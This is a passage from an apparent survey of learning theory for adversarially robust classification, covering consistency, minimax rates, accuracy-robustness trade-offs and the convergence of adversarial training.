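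*Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021) uses the ordinary Bayes risk as the benchmark instead. It lets the attack set vary from input to input so that robustness does not reduce accuracy. The attacker may move $x$ to any point that is closer to $x$, by a fixed factor, than to any input where the Bayes classifier does not favour the same label as at $x$. Nearest-neighbour rules are consistent in this setting if the number of neighbours $k_n$ grows faster than $\log n$ but more slowly than the sample size $n$.

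Ordinary consistency allows the number of neighbours $k_n$ to grow at any speed below $n$, but growth of order $\log n$ is too slow for robust consistency. It fails, for example, when inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$ and the label at $x$ is positive with probability $x$. A vote among $\log n$ neighbours is wrong at a given location with a probability that shrinks only like a power of $1/n$. Near $x=\tfrac12$ the exponent is small, and there are so many separate groups of neighbours that some of them vote wrongly, while the attacker needs only one such group within reach.

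### When the radius shrinks with the sample

If the radius $\varepsilon_n$ tends to zero, the natural target becomes the ordinary Bayes classifier. If the learner may use any classifier, the radius must not shrink too fast. In the example with 10% negative labels, let $\varepsilon_n=n^{-2}$. Then almost no attack sets in the sample overlap, so robust ERM can fit nearly every label, including the noisy ones. If the learner gives each point between training examples the label of the nearest example, the ordinary error tends to 0.18 instead of 0.1.

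In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) bound the distance between the positive region of an adversarial Bayes classifier and that of the ordinary Bayes classifier. They assume that the difference between the class densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the ordinary boundary. Within any bounded area, the distance between the two regions is then at most of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ if the ordinary boundary may have corners, and at most of order $\varepsilon$ if it is smooth. An earlier bound was of order $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$, which is much weaker when the dimension $d$ is large.

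Frank's example illustrates the smooth case, since for small radii the attack shifts the ordinary boundary by only $\varepsilon/3$, to $(1+\varepsilon)/3$.

Morris and colleagues extend their result to samples when both classes have densities bounded away from zero on the same bounded region. With high probability, the minimiser of the empirical adversarial risk is equally close to the Bayes classifier if the number of examples $n$ is at least of order $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$, where $d$ is the input dimension and $C$ is a constant between 3/2 and 3. With $C=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 examples for two input dimensions and $10^{20}$ for ten.

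Networks of limited complexity cannot fit arbitrary labels, so the radius can shrink faster for them. Liu and colleagues bound the excess ordinary surrogate risk of their estimator, relative to the best smooth function, by a term of order $n^{-\alpha/(2d+3\alpha)}$ plus a multiple of $\varepsilon_n$. This bound tends to zero however fast the radius shrinks.

A slowly shrinking attack can still affect which classifier the network approaches. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, study two-layer ReLU networks trained with a penalty on the weights. Their objective adds to the ordinary loss the amount by which an attack can push the network's output in the wrong direction. It coincides with adversarial training for certain losses and classes. If the weight penalty shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon_n$ and the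 number of hidden units grows faster than $1/\varepsilon_n^2$, they require that

$$\frac{(\log n)^{3/2}}{\varepsilon_n\sqrt n}\to0.$$

Some subsequence of the minimisers then converges to a function with the lowest ordinary risk. Among such functions, the limit minimises the average size of the gradient plus a multiple of a measure of network complexity. For coordinate-wise attacks, the size of the gradient is the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates, and minimising this sum favours functions that respond to few inputs at a time.

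The condition ensures that sampling error is smaller than the effect of the attack. Functions with the same ordinary risk differ in the objective only by amounts of order $\varepsilon_n$, and larger random errors would hide these differences. The choice $\varepsilon_n=n^{-1/3}$ satisfies the condition, but the ratio becomes small only for very large samples. It is about 6 at 60,000 examples and stays above 1 until the sample size reaches about $3\times10^{13}$.

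## Optimal rates and the price of robustness

A lower bound applies to every estimator, so comparing it with one estimator's convergence rate shows whether another could do better. Lower bounds also show how much more data a learner needs, or how much more error it must accept, because of the attack.

### How to prove a lower bound

The usual proof picks distributions from the family that are hard to tell apart using $n$ examples but require different classifiers. Every learner then does badly on at least one of them, because its worst risk over them is at least its average risk.

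Suppose all inputs are identical and the label is positive with probability either $\tfrac12+\gamma$ or $\tfrac12-\gamma$. Predicting the less likely label raises the error by $2\gamma$. Standard inequalities show that no event based on $n$ examples differs in probability between the two cases by more than about $2\gamma\sqrt n$. At $\gamma=1/(4\sqrt n)$ this is about 1/2, so if the two cases are equally likely, any learner picks the wrong label at least a quarter of the time. The average excess risk is then at least $2\gamma/4=1/(8\sqrt n)$, so no estimator can have a worst-case rate faster than $1/\sqrt n$. A larger $\gamma$ would make each mistake increase the error more, but would also make mistakes easier to avoid.

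Assouad's lemma extends this to many choices. If the inputs fall into $m$ regions, and each region has its own choice that is this hard to detect, every learner gets at least $m/4$ of the choices wrong on average.

### A gap of about $\sqrt d$ between normal distributions

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents a simple problem in which an attack greatly increases the required sample size. The two labels are equally likely, and an input with label $y$ is normally distributed around $y\mu$, with independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ coordinates. The unknown vector $\mu$ has length $\sqrt d$, so its coordinates have typical size 1, and $\sigma$ is at most a small multiple of $d^{1/4}$.

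One example $(x,y)$ is enough to achieve an ordinary error of 1%. The learner sets $w=yx$ and predicts the sign of $w\cdot x'$ for a new input $x'$. Each coordinate of $w$ is mostly noise, but the signal adds up across coordinates to give $w\cdot\mu\approx d$. The noise in $w\cdot x'$ has a standard deviation of about $\sigma^2\sqrt d$, which at the permitted noise levels is small enough relative to $d$ for 1% error.

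An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$ can lower the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. After one example $\|w\|_1$ is about $0.8\sigma d$, so the attack cancels the signal once $\varepsilon$ exceeds roughly $1.25/\sigma$. Averaging $y_ix_i$ over $n$ examples divides the noise in $w$ by $\sqrt n$. The signal then outweighs the attack if $n$ is at least of order $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ at the highest noise level. Schmidt and colleagues prove that this many examples are enough for an adversarial risk of 1% at radii up to 1/4. They also prove that with fewer than a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, every learning algorithm has an expected adversarial risk of almost 1/2, which is no better than a constant prediction.

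For the lower bound, they draw the coordinates of $\mu$ at random from a standard normal distribution. Let $m$ be the average of $\mu$ given the training set. To the learner, a new positive input is then normally distributed around $m$ and a new negative input around $-m$. With few examples, every coordinate of $m$ is small. If none exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size, the attacker can subtract $m$ from every positive and add it to every negative, which gives both classes the same distribution. The same two shifts work against every classifier trained on the sample.

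The constants keep the gap small in moderate dimensions. With 784 input dimensions, $\varepsilon=0.25$ and a noise level at which one example gives an ordinary error of about 1%, the averaging rule has an adversarial risk of about 25% after one example and about 1% after four. Even with 100 million input dimensions, the lower bound guarantees an adversarial risk near 1/2 only for up to six examples.

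The gap also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$ and matches its class with probability $\tfrac12+\tau$, where $\tau$ is of order $d^{-1/4}$. One example is again enough for an ordinary error of 1%, while linear rules need about $\sqrt d$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to resist attacks of radius comparable to $\tau$. But rounding each coordinate to $+1$ or $-1$ undoes every attack of radius below 1, so a learner that does this first needs only one example. The pixels in MNIST are nearly black or white, and adding a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images networks needed to become robust. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

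### The optimal rate for normal distributions

In *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) allow any mean vectors $\pm\mu$, any shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and any closed, convex and symmetric attack set. Their benchmark is the lowest adversarial risk any classifier can achieve.

Without an attack, the difficulty of the problem depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, $2\sqrt{\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu}$, which is the distance between the class means in units of the noise. An optimal attack moves each class by a fixed vector towards the other. The adversarial signal-to-noise ratio is what remains after the most damaging shift within the radius:

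$$r=\min_{\|z\|\le\varepsilon}\,2\sqrt{(\mu-z)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z)}.$$

The lowest adversarial risk is $\Phi(-r/2)$. In the earlier example with means $\pm1$ and variance 1, an attack of radius 0.5 lowers the ratio $r$ from 2 to 1.

Problems with the same ordinary ratio can differ greatly in $r$. Suppose there are 784 inputs with unit variance and a mean vector of length 6, and the attacker can change each coordinate by up to $6/28\approx0.21$. If the mean is spread evenly over the coordinates, the attacker can erase it and force a risk of 1/2. If the mean lies in a single coordinate, the lowest adversarial risk is about four in a billion.

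Dan and colleagues prove that, over all normal distributions with adversarial ratio $r$, the best worst-case excess risk is of order

$$e^{-\left(\frac18+o(1)\right)r^2}\,\frac dn,$$

where $o(1)$ stands for a term that vanishes as $r$ grows. The exponent comes from the slope of $\Phi(-r/2)$. A small loss of separation raises the error in proportion to the normal density at $r/2$, which is proportional to $e^{-r^2/8}$. In the abstract on the conference proceedings' website, Dan and colleagues give 1/2 instead of 1/8. That would be correct if the definition of $r$ lacked its factor of 2, but the final paper includes this factor and derives 1/8, as do the slides by Dan and colleagues.

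Their estimator computes the sample mean and covariance, finds the attacker's best shift for these estimates, and uses the best linear rule for the shifted classes. The rule's weights have errors of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, but the risk is flat at its minimum, so the excess risk is of order $d/n$. The averaging rule of Schmidt and colleagues does not generally converge to the best robust rule. In one simulated setting with 50 inputs and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the mean is 0.6 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the others. The attacker can cancel the mean in every coordinate but the first, but the averaging rule still uses all 50, and its excess adversarial risk tends to about 0.064.

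The lower bound follows from a known lower bound for ordinary classification. If the class means of any ordinary problem with ratio $r$ are moved apart by the shift that the attacker can best undo, the new problem has adversarial ratio $r$. Since the attacker can move the classes back, every classifier's excess adversarial risk in the new problem is at least its ordinary excess risk in the old one.

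This comparison holds for a fixed classifier, but moving the means also changes the training data, and the proof omits this effect. The theorem is still true because the family includes noise of any size, and the attack hardly matters when the noise is very large. But at a fixed noise level, the attacked problem can be easier to learn than the ordinary problem with the same ratio. For example, with unit noise and a Euclidean attack, the means must be farther apart to give the same ratio under attack, which makes their direction easier to estimate.

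In this model, the attack makes classification harder by lowering the signal-to-noise ratio. If the ratio falls from 6 to 4, the exponential factor in the excess risk grows about twelvefold. The lowest attainable risk also rises, from 0.0013 to 0.023, so the excess does not grow relative to that minimum.

### Excess risk and the decision boundary

For normal distributions that differ only in their means, the best boundary is flat. Zhang and colleagues study much more general boundaries, for inputs in the unit cube and Euclidean attacks. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability of a positive label at $x$. The ordinary Bayes classifier predicts positive where $\eta(x)\ge\tfrac12$. Write $\mathcal E_\varepsilon(f)$ for the adversarial risk of a classifier $f$ minus the ordinary Bayes risk, and $\mathcal E_0(f)$ for its ordinary excess risk. Let $B_\varepsilon(f)$ be the probability that an input lies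 within $\varepsilon$ of a point to which $f$ gives the other label. Then, for every classifier and distribution,

$$\tfrac12\big(\mathcal E_0(f)+B_\varepsilon(f)\big)\ \le\ \mathcal E_\varepsilon(f)\ \le\ \mathcal E_0(f)+B_\varepsilon(f).$$

To prove this, fix an input $x$ and let $\Delta=|\eta(x)-\tfrac12|$. The Bayes classifier errs at $x$ with probability $\tfrac12-\Delta$. The ordinary excess risk of $f$ at $x$ is 0 if $f$ agrees with the Bayes classifier and $2\Delta$ otherwise.

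If $f$ assigns the same label to every point in the attack set of $x$, the attack has no effect. The adversarial excess at $x$ then equals the ordinary excess, $x$ contributes nothing to $B_\varepsilon(f)$, and both inequalities hold.

If $f$ uses both labels on the attack set, the attacker can always produce an error, so the adversarial excess at $x$ is $1-(\tfrac12-\Delta)=\tfrac12+\Delta$. The contribution of $x$ to $\mathcal E_0(f)+B_\varepsilon(f)$ is either $1$ or $1+2\Delta$. The excess does not exceed this contribution, because $\Delta\le\tfrac12$ makes the excess at most $1$. The excess is also at least half the contribution, because the contribution is at most $1+2\Delta=2(\tfrac12+\Delta)$. Averaging over $x$ completes the proof.

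For the earlier rule that predicts negative in tiny intervals around noisy examples, $\mathcal E_0$ tends to 0 and $B_\varepsilon$ to 1 as the sample grows. The excess adversarial risk tends to 0.9, between the bounds 1/2 and 1.

The boundary term does not depend on the labels in the data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) use a similar split into accuracy and stability, and estimate the stability part from unlabelled inputs. They show that, in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, robust learning can be almost as easy as ordinary learning given enough unlabelled data.

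### Smoothness, margin and the two-term rate

Zhang and colleagues' family of distributions is defined by three main conditions:

- **Smoothness.** For $\beta_j\le1$, moving coordinate $j$ by $t$ changes $\eta$ by at most $L|t|^{\beta_j}$. Larger values of $\beta_j$ impose similar limits on derivatives.
- **Margin.** The probability that $\eta(x)$ lies within $t$ of 1/2 is at most $Ct^\alpha$. A larger $\alpha$ means fewer inputs with nearly ambiguous labels.
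- **Density.** The inputs have a density on the cube that stays between two positive constants.

For uniform inputs on $[0,1]$, the function $\eta(x)=x$ has $\alpha=1$. If $\eta$ instead flattens at the boundary like a signed square, $\alpha$ is 1/2. The theory also requires $\alpha\bar\beta\le d$ and $\alpha\min(1,\beta_{\max})\le1$, where $\bar\beta$ is the harmonic mean of the $\beta_j$ and $\beta_{\max}$ the largest. With $\beta$ for the smallest, the minimax rate for $\mathcal E_\varepsilon$ is

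$$n^{-\frac{\bar\beta(1+\alpha)}{2\bar\beta+d}}+\psi(\varepsilon),\qquad
\psi(\varepsilon)=\begin{cases}\varepsilon^{\frac{\beta(1+\alpha)}{\beta+1}}&\text{if }\alpha\beta<1,\\[2pt]\varepsilon\log(e/\varepsilon)&\text{if }\alpha\beta=1\text{ and }\beta>1,\\[2pt]\varepsilon&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The first term is the rate for ordinary classification. The second remains even for a learner who knows the distribution exactly. As the smoothness or the margin exponent increases, it changes from a fractional power of $\varepsilon$ to linear scaling:

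| Smallest smoothness $\beta$, with $\alpha=\tfrac12$ | Attack term | Reduction when $\varepsilon$ falls from 0.01 to 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 3.2-fold |
| 1 | $\varepsilon^{3/4}$ | 5.6-fold |
| 2 | $\varepsilon\log(e/\varepsilon)$ | 7.1-fold |
| 3 | $\varepsilon$ | 10-fold |

Only the roughest direction affects the attack term. With two inputs and $\alpha=\tfrac12$, raising the smoothness of one coordinate from 1 to 3 improves the statistical term from $n^{-0.375}$ to $n^{-0.45}$ but leaves the attack term at $\varepsilon^{3/4}$.

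The estimator that attains the rate divides the cube into cells, fits a polynomial to the labels in each cell, and predicts positive where the polynomial is at least 1/2. Suppose all coordinates have smoothness $\beta$, the cells have width $h$, and sampling noise is small. The polynomials are accurate to about $h^\beta$, so mistakes occur mainly where $\eta$ is within about $h^\beta$ of 1/2. Such inputs have probability of order $h^{\alpha\beta}$, and a mistake at one of them raises its error probability by at most about $h^\beta$, so the ordinary excess risk is of order $h^{\beta(1+\alpha)}$.

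These uncertain inputs occupy about $h^{\alpha\beta-d}$ cells. Each cell can contain a piece of boundary with area of order $h^{d-1}$, and the attacker can exploit inputs within $\varepsilon$ of it. The boundary term is therefore of order $\varepsilon h^{\alpha\beta-1}$. When $\alpha\beta<1$, narrower cells make this term larger because they allow a more irregular boundary. Setting the two terms equal gives $h=\varepsilon^{1/(\beta+1)}$ and the attack term in the formula. If the sample is too small for cells of this width, the learner uses the wider cells that are best for ordinary classification.

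### The erase-or-retain argument

No classifier can avoid these terms in the worst case. For the statistical term, Zhang and colleagues use Assouad's lemma with cells of width $h$ where $\eta$ lies about $h^\beta$ above or below 1/2. A cell contains about $nh^d$ examples, too few to tell which side of 1/2 $\eta$ is on if $nh^{d+2\beta}$ is at most a small constant. The margin condition allows such cells to have total probability $h^{\alpha\beta}$. The learner misclassifies a constant fraction of them, so its excess risk is of order $h^{\beta(1+\alpha)}$. With $h=n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$, this gives the first term of the rate.

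The argument for the attack term does not involve a sample. Consider an interval of the first coordinate where $\eta$ crosses 1/2, with stretches of width $h$ on which it is at least $h^\beta$ above or below. A classifier can erase this variation by giving the whole interval one label. It is then wrong on one of the stretches, which adds about $h\cdot h^\beta=h^{\beta+1}$ to its ordinary excess risk. If the classifier instead retains both labels, the interval contains a boundary, and the attacker can exploit inputs over a length of order $\varepsilon$. Either way, the cost is at least a constant times

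$$\min\big(h^{\beta+1},\,\varepsilon\big).$$

At $h=\varepsilon^{1/(\beta+1)}$ the two losses are equal. When $\alpha\beta<1$, the margin condition allows about $h^{\alpha\beta-1}$ such intervals, so the total loss is $\varepsilon h^{\alpha\beta-1}=\varepsilon^{\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)}$. When $\alpha\beta>1$, a single crossing gives the linear term. When $\alpha\beta=1$ and $\beta>1$, a function can oscillate at about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ different scales near one point. Each scale adds a loss of about $\varepsilon$, which gives the logarithmic factor.

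The attack term depends on whether the attacker knows the fitted classifier. In 2021, Xing and colleagues obtained a smaller term, $\varepsilon^{\beta(1+\alpha)}$ for $\beta\le1$, for attacks chosen without reference to that classifier. With $\beta=1$ and $\alpha=\tfrac12$, this is $\varepsilon^{3/2}$ instead of $\varepsilon^{3/4}$.

### The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

Wide cells smooth the boundary but miss real variation in the labels. A classifier with the best adversarial rate can therefore have a suboptimal ordinary rate, and vice versa.

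For a one-dimensional input with smoothness 1, margin exponent 1/2 and $\varepsilon=n^{-1/2}$, the statistical term is $n^{-1/2}$ and the attack term is $\varepsilon^{3/4}=n^{-3/8}$. The attack term is larger, so the best adversarial rate is $n^{-3/8}$. The corresponding cell width is $\varepsilon^{1/2}=n^{-1/4}$, which gives an ordinary excess risk that is also of order $n^{-3/8}$.

A learner who insists on the optimal ordinary rate, $n^{-1/2}$, needs cells of width $n^{-1/3}$. The boundary term is then $\varepsilon h^{-1/2}=n^{-1/2}\cdot n^{1/6}=n^{-1/3}$. Zhang and colleagues prove that no classifier with the optimal ordinary rate over the whole family can improve on this. For a million examples, with all constants set to 1, the two choices compare as follows:

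| Goal | Cell width | Ordinary excess risk | Boundary term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best adversarial rate | 0.032 | 0.0056 | 0.0056 |
| Best ordinary rate | 0.010 | 0.0010 | 0.0100 |

The adversarial rates differ by a factor of $n^{1/24}$, which is 1.8 for a million examples and reaches 2 at about 17 million. The ordinary rates differ by a factor of $n^{1/8}$, which is 5.6 for a million examples. In this example, a small gain in robustness comes with a much larger loss of ordinary accuracy.

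More generally, suppose the learner's expected ordinary excess risk may not exceed a budget $b$ for any distribution in the family. If $b$ is at least a large constant times the ordinary minimax rate, $\beta\le1$ and $\alpha\beta<1$, the attack contributes

$$\begin{cases}\varepsilon^{\alpha\beta}&\text{if }b\le\varepsilon^{\beta(1+\alpha)},\\[2pt]\varepsilon\,b^{-\frac{1-\alpha\beta}{\beta(1+\alpha)}}&\text{if }\varepsilon^{\beta(1+\alpha)}<b\le\varepsilon^{\frac{\beta(1+\alpha)}{\beta+1}},\\[2pt]\varepsilon^{\frac{\beta(1+\alpha)}{\beta+1}}&\text{for larger }b.\end{cases}$$

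With $\beta=1$, $\alpha=\tfrac12$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and constants set to 1, the attack term is 0.1 for budgets up to 0.001. It then falls to 0.032 as the budget rises to 0.032, and larger budgets don't reduce it further. The lower bound again uses the erase-or-retain argument. With a small budget, the classifier can erase only some of the intervals, and the attacker exploits the rest.

The conflict disappears when the radius is small enough for the statistical term to dominate, which in the one-input example means below about $n^{-2/3}$. For normal distributions, the conflict depends on the class probabilities. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) shows that no classifier minimises both risks when these are unequal. If the means are $\pm1$, the variance is 1 and positives are three times as common as negatives, the best ordinary threshold is $-0.55$ and the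 best threshold at radius 0.5 is $-1.10$. With equally common classes, both thresholds are 0.

### An adaptive classifier and its tests

The best cell widths depend on the smoothness of $\eta$, which the learner does not know. Zhang and colleagues set aside about $n/\log n$ examples for validation and use the rest to fit classifiers with many combinations of widths. They keep the classifier with the lowest adversarial risk on the validation set. The learner needs to know the attack radius but not $\alpha$ or the smoothness values. The selected classifier's expected excess risk is at most twice that of the best candidate, plus a selection error. If $\alpha\bar\beta<d$, this error is smaller than the statistical term, so the procedure attains the minimax rate without an extra logarithmic factor.

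The practical version, called ALPHA, repeats the procedure on 11 random splits and takes a majority vote. In a simulation with 400 examples, choosing the widths by adversarial validation gave lower adversarial risk than choosing them by ordinary validation, and the advantage grew with the radius. The ordinary excess risk rose only modestly.

Zhang and colleagues also tested ALPHA on the Wisconsin breast-cancer data, which contain 357 benign and 212 malignant cases. They used three measurements of cell nuclei, converted to ranks between 0 and 1, and randomly split the data 80/20 into training and test sets 100 times. They trained every method for an attack radius of 0.08. The table gives each method's test error averaged over 17 radii from 0 to 0.08.

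| Method | Mean test error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| ALPHA | 0.0635 | 0.0017 |
| Adversarial training of a neural network | 0.0679 | 0.0018 |
| TRADES | 0.0701 | 0.0019 |
| Nearest neighbours after adversarial pruning | 0.0892 | 0.0022 |
| Robust one-nearest-neighbour rule | 0.0961 | 0.0024 |

The advantage over adversarial training is 0.0044, or about half a case in a test set of 114. It comes mainly from the larger radii. The 100 splits reuse the same 569 cases, so the standard errors do not measure how much the results would vary with new patients.

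This test also provides little evidence about high-dimensional data. Dividing each of 784 pixels into just two ranges produces $2^{784}$ cells. With smoothness 1 and margin exponent 1/2, halving the statistical term at that dimension takes about $10^{158}$ times as many examples. Because this rate is minimax, no other method can improve on it over the whole family.

### Why distribution-free theorems find no extra cost

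The 2026 theorems on VC classes show that, in the worst case over distributions and attacks, robust learning requires a number of examples of the same order as ordinary learning. This is compatible with the penalties for robustness described above because the results use different families and benchmarks.

| Family of distributions | Benchmark | Effect of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All distributions, for a class of VC dimension $v$ | Lowest adversarial risk in the class | No change in the worst-case order of the sample size |
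| Normal, with means of length $\sqrt d$ and high noise | Fixed adversarial risk of 1% | Up to about $\sqrt d$ times as many examples |
| Normal, with adversarial ratio $r$ | Lowest adversarial risk of any classifier | Same form of rate, but a lower signal-to-noise ratio |
| Smooth $\eta$ with a margin condition | Ordinary Bayes risk | An added term that more data cannot remove |

Order $d$ examples are enough to learn a linear rule without an attack, and Schmidt and colleagues asked whether they are also enough under attack. The VC theorems show that they are, and Dohmatob's rate for linear rules also matches the ordinary rate up to a logarithmic factor. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, about $\sqrt d$ examples are enough for robust learning, well below the distribution-free requirement. The gap between robust and ordinary learning in this model arises because ordinary learning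 is exceptionally easy there and needs only one example.

The attack term in the rate of Zhang and colleagues appears because their benchmark is the ordinary Bayes risk. In the worst case, the attack unavoidably increases the risk by an amount of order $\psi(\varepsilon)$. This increase cancels out in the VC theorems, whose benchmark includes the attack. When the attack term dominates, the rate of Zhang and colleagues does not determine how quickly a learner can approach the best classifier under attack, because their theorem bounds only the total excess over the ordinary Bayes risk.

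## How close training comes to the minimax solution

Most of the theorems so far assume that the learner solves the minimax problem exactly. Adversarial training of a neural network approximates both the inner maximum and the outer minimum with gradient steps, so it may miss the worst input, the best weights, or both.

### Finding the attack

Let $\ell(\theta;x,y)$ be the loss of a network with weights $\theta$. If the attacker may change every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$, projected gradient ascent repeats the step

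$$x_{k+1}=\Pi\big(x_k+s\cdot\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x_k,y)\big).$$

The sign moves each coordinate by $s$ in the direction that raises the loss, however small its derivative. The projection $\Pi$ moves any coordinate that is more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to that limit. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point in the attack set. For CIFAR-10 they train with seven steps of size 2 at radius 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

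For a linear classifier, the signs of the loss gradient never change, so enough steps reach the exact worst input. The loss of a deep network has many local maxima, and ascent can stop at any of them. Mądry and colleagues restarted the ascent from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The maxima were far apart, but their losses were close together and had no outliers. The experiment supports their conjecture that attacks using only gradients will not find much higher losses, but it cannot rule out a higher maximum that gradient steps seldom reach.

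The networks trained in "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" still made more errors under longer attacks. One CIFAR-10 network classified 50.0% of test images correctly under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 93.2% under one run of 40 steps to 89.3% under 20 runs of 100 steps. Accuracy measured this way is only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst attack.

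Training against a weak attack can leave a network defenseless against a stronger one. Another CIFAR-10 network, trained against a single gradient step, classified 95.1% of test images correctly under that attack but none under a seven-step attack. The fixed-multiplier method of Sinha and colleagues avoids local maxima, but only when the network is smooth and the penalty is large enough.

### Danskin's theorem and the descent step

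After the attack, the learner holds the altered inputs fixed and takes an ordinary gradient step in the weights. This ignores the fact that the worst inputs change with the weights. Mądry and colleagues justify it with Danskin's theorem, which concerns the worst-case loss

$$\phi(\theta)=\max_{x'\in A(x)}\ell(\theta;x',y).$$

The theorem requires a compact attack set and a loss that is differentiable in $\theta$, with a gradient that is continuous in $\theta$ and $x'$ together. The rate at which $\phi$ changes in a direction $u$ is then

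$$\phi'(\theta;u)=\max_{x^*}\ u\cdot\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta;x^*,y),$$

where $x^*$ ranges over all the worst inputs. If there is only one, $\phi$ is differentiable and its gradient is the gradient of the loss at that input, so the learner can ignore the attacker's response to a small step.

Neural network training violates these conditions because ReLU and max-pooling units are not differentiable everywhere, and gradient ascent finds only local maxima. Mądry and colleagues argue that training almost never reaches the non-differentiable points exactly, and that a local maximum is the global maximum over some smaller attack set. A training step that uses this local maximum then reduces the loss against an attacker confined to that smaller set.

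Training can also go wrong when several inputs tie for worst, because the negative gradient at one of them may not be a descent direction for $\phi$. A corollary in the same paper states that any nonzero negative gradient at a worst input is a descent direction. The proof shows only that $\phi$ rises along the gradient, and $\phi$ need not fall in the opposite direction at a kink. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre et al., 2023) gives a counterexample in which a step along the negative gradient raises the worst-case loss at every learning rate.

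For example, suppose the losses on two inputs are $1+2\theta_1+\theta_2$ and $1-\theta_1+\theta_2$ near $\theta=(0,0)$, so both equal 1 at the start. The first loss has gradient $(2,1)$, so a gradient descent step of size 0.1 on that loss alone moves $\theta$ to $(-0.2,-0.1)$. This lowers the first loss to 0.5 but raises the second to 1.1. Moving to $(0,-0.1)$ would have lowered both to 0.9.

Latorre and colleagues therefore look for a direction that works against several adversarial examples at once. On CIFAR-10, their method increased robustness faster early in training for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation, a standard rescaling of each layer's values. Ordinary projected-gradient training did better for ReLU networks with batch normalisation, and they know of no theory that explains why.

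Training can converge even if some steps raise the worst-case loss $\phi$. When the loss is convex in the weights, its gradient at any worst-case input is a subgradient of $\phi$, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) notes. A small enough step against a subgradient always brings the weights closer to any point with a lower $\phi$, even if the step raises $\phi$. Deep networks lack this guarantee because their losses are not convex in the weights.

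### Two optimisation errors in the excess risk

Both approximations fit into the excess-risk bound for robust ERM. Let $\tilde R(h)$ be the average training loss under the attack that the algorithm finds, which is never above $\hat R_\varepsilon(h)$. For the trained network $\hat h$, define the attack error and the descent error as

$$a=\hat R_\varepsilon(\hat h)-\tilde R(\hat h),\qquad b=\tilde R(\hat h)-\min_{h\in H}\tilde R(h).$$

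Because $\min\tilde R\le\min\hat R_\varepsilon$, the empirical adversarial risk of $\hat h$ is at most $a+b$ above the minimum. With the uniform deviation $D$ from before,

$$R_\varepsilon(\hat h)-\min_{h\in H}R_\varepsilon(h)\le 2D+a+b.$$

The attack error matters only at the final network. A learner can therefore train with an attack that takes little compute, provided that this attack raises the final network's loss nearly as much as the worst attack would. The learner observes $\tilde R(\hat h)$ but not the attack error $a$. Running a stronger attack after training gives a lower bound on $a$. For example, a stronger attack raised the error rate on test images from 4.9% to 100% for the network trained against one gradient step.

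### A guarantee for shallow networks

Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, describe two earlier convergence results for adversarial training. Ruiqi Gao and colleagues (2019) covered networks with smooth activations, but could not keep the attack radius constant as the width grew. Yi Zhang and colleagues (2020) covered ReLU networks, but needed strongly separated training data. Both results concern only training error.

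Li and Telgarsky bound the population risk for general data distributions with two classes. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and fixed random output signs, so training changes only the first-layer weights. They use the logistic loss and assume an oracle that returns an exact worst-case input for every training example at every step, so the attack error is zero.

Training stops once the weights have moved a preset distance from their random starting values, and the learner keeps the weights that had the lowest training risk up to that point. Within this distance the network's output is nearly linear in its weights, which makes descent on the convex loss tractable and limits the complexity of the networks that training can reach.

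The three remaining errors are the optimisation error, which falls with the number of steps, the sampling error, which falls with the number of examples $n$, and the error from treating the network as linear, which falls with its width. If the width grows like $\sqrt n$ and the number of steps like $n$, with suitable scaling of the output and step size, the adversarial logistic risk converges to the lowest value that any measurable function can attain. For 60,000 examples, ignoring constants, this requires about 245 hidden units and 60,000 steps, with 3.6 billion exact attacks in total.

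Li and Telgarsky turn this into a guarantee on errors by letting the learner choose the cutoff between the two labels, which avoids the inconsistency of convex losses. At the best cutoff, the excess adversarial error is at most on the order of the square root of the excess logistic risk. Reducing this bound tenfold therefore requires reducing the excess logistic risk a hundredfold.

The theorem covers only a short early phase of training. Under attack, its sampling error also increases with the network's width, so the width must grow more slowly than the sample size. Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks resisted attacks better, while small ones trained against strong attacks could end up predicting the same class for every input. Li and Telgarsky suggest that a good robust classifier may be too complicated for a small network to represent. They leave open whether training with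 projected gradient ascent could replace the oracle. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks with Smooth Activation* analyses two-layer networks beyond the early phase, also without assumptions about the data distribution.

### Algorithmic stability

For deep networks, the uniform deviation $D$ is usually too large to be informative. Stability analysis avoids using $D$ by studying only the networks that a particular algorithm produces. An algorithm is uniformly stable with constant $\beta$ if replacing one training example changes its expected loss at any point by at most $\beta$. The expected gap between population and training risk is then also at most $\beta$, because a training example differs from a fresh one only in that the algorithm was trained on it.

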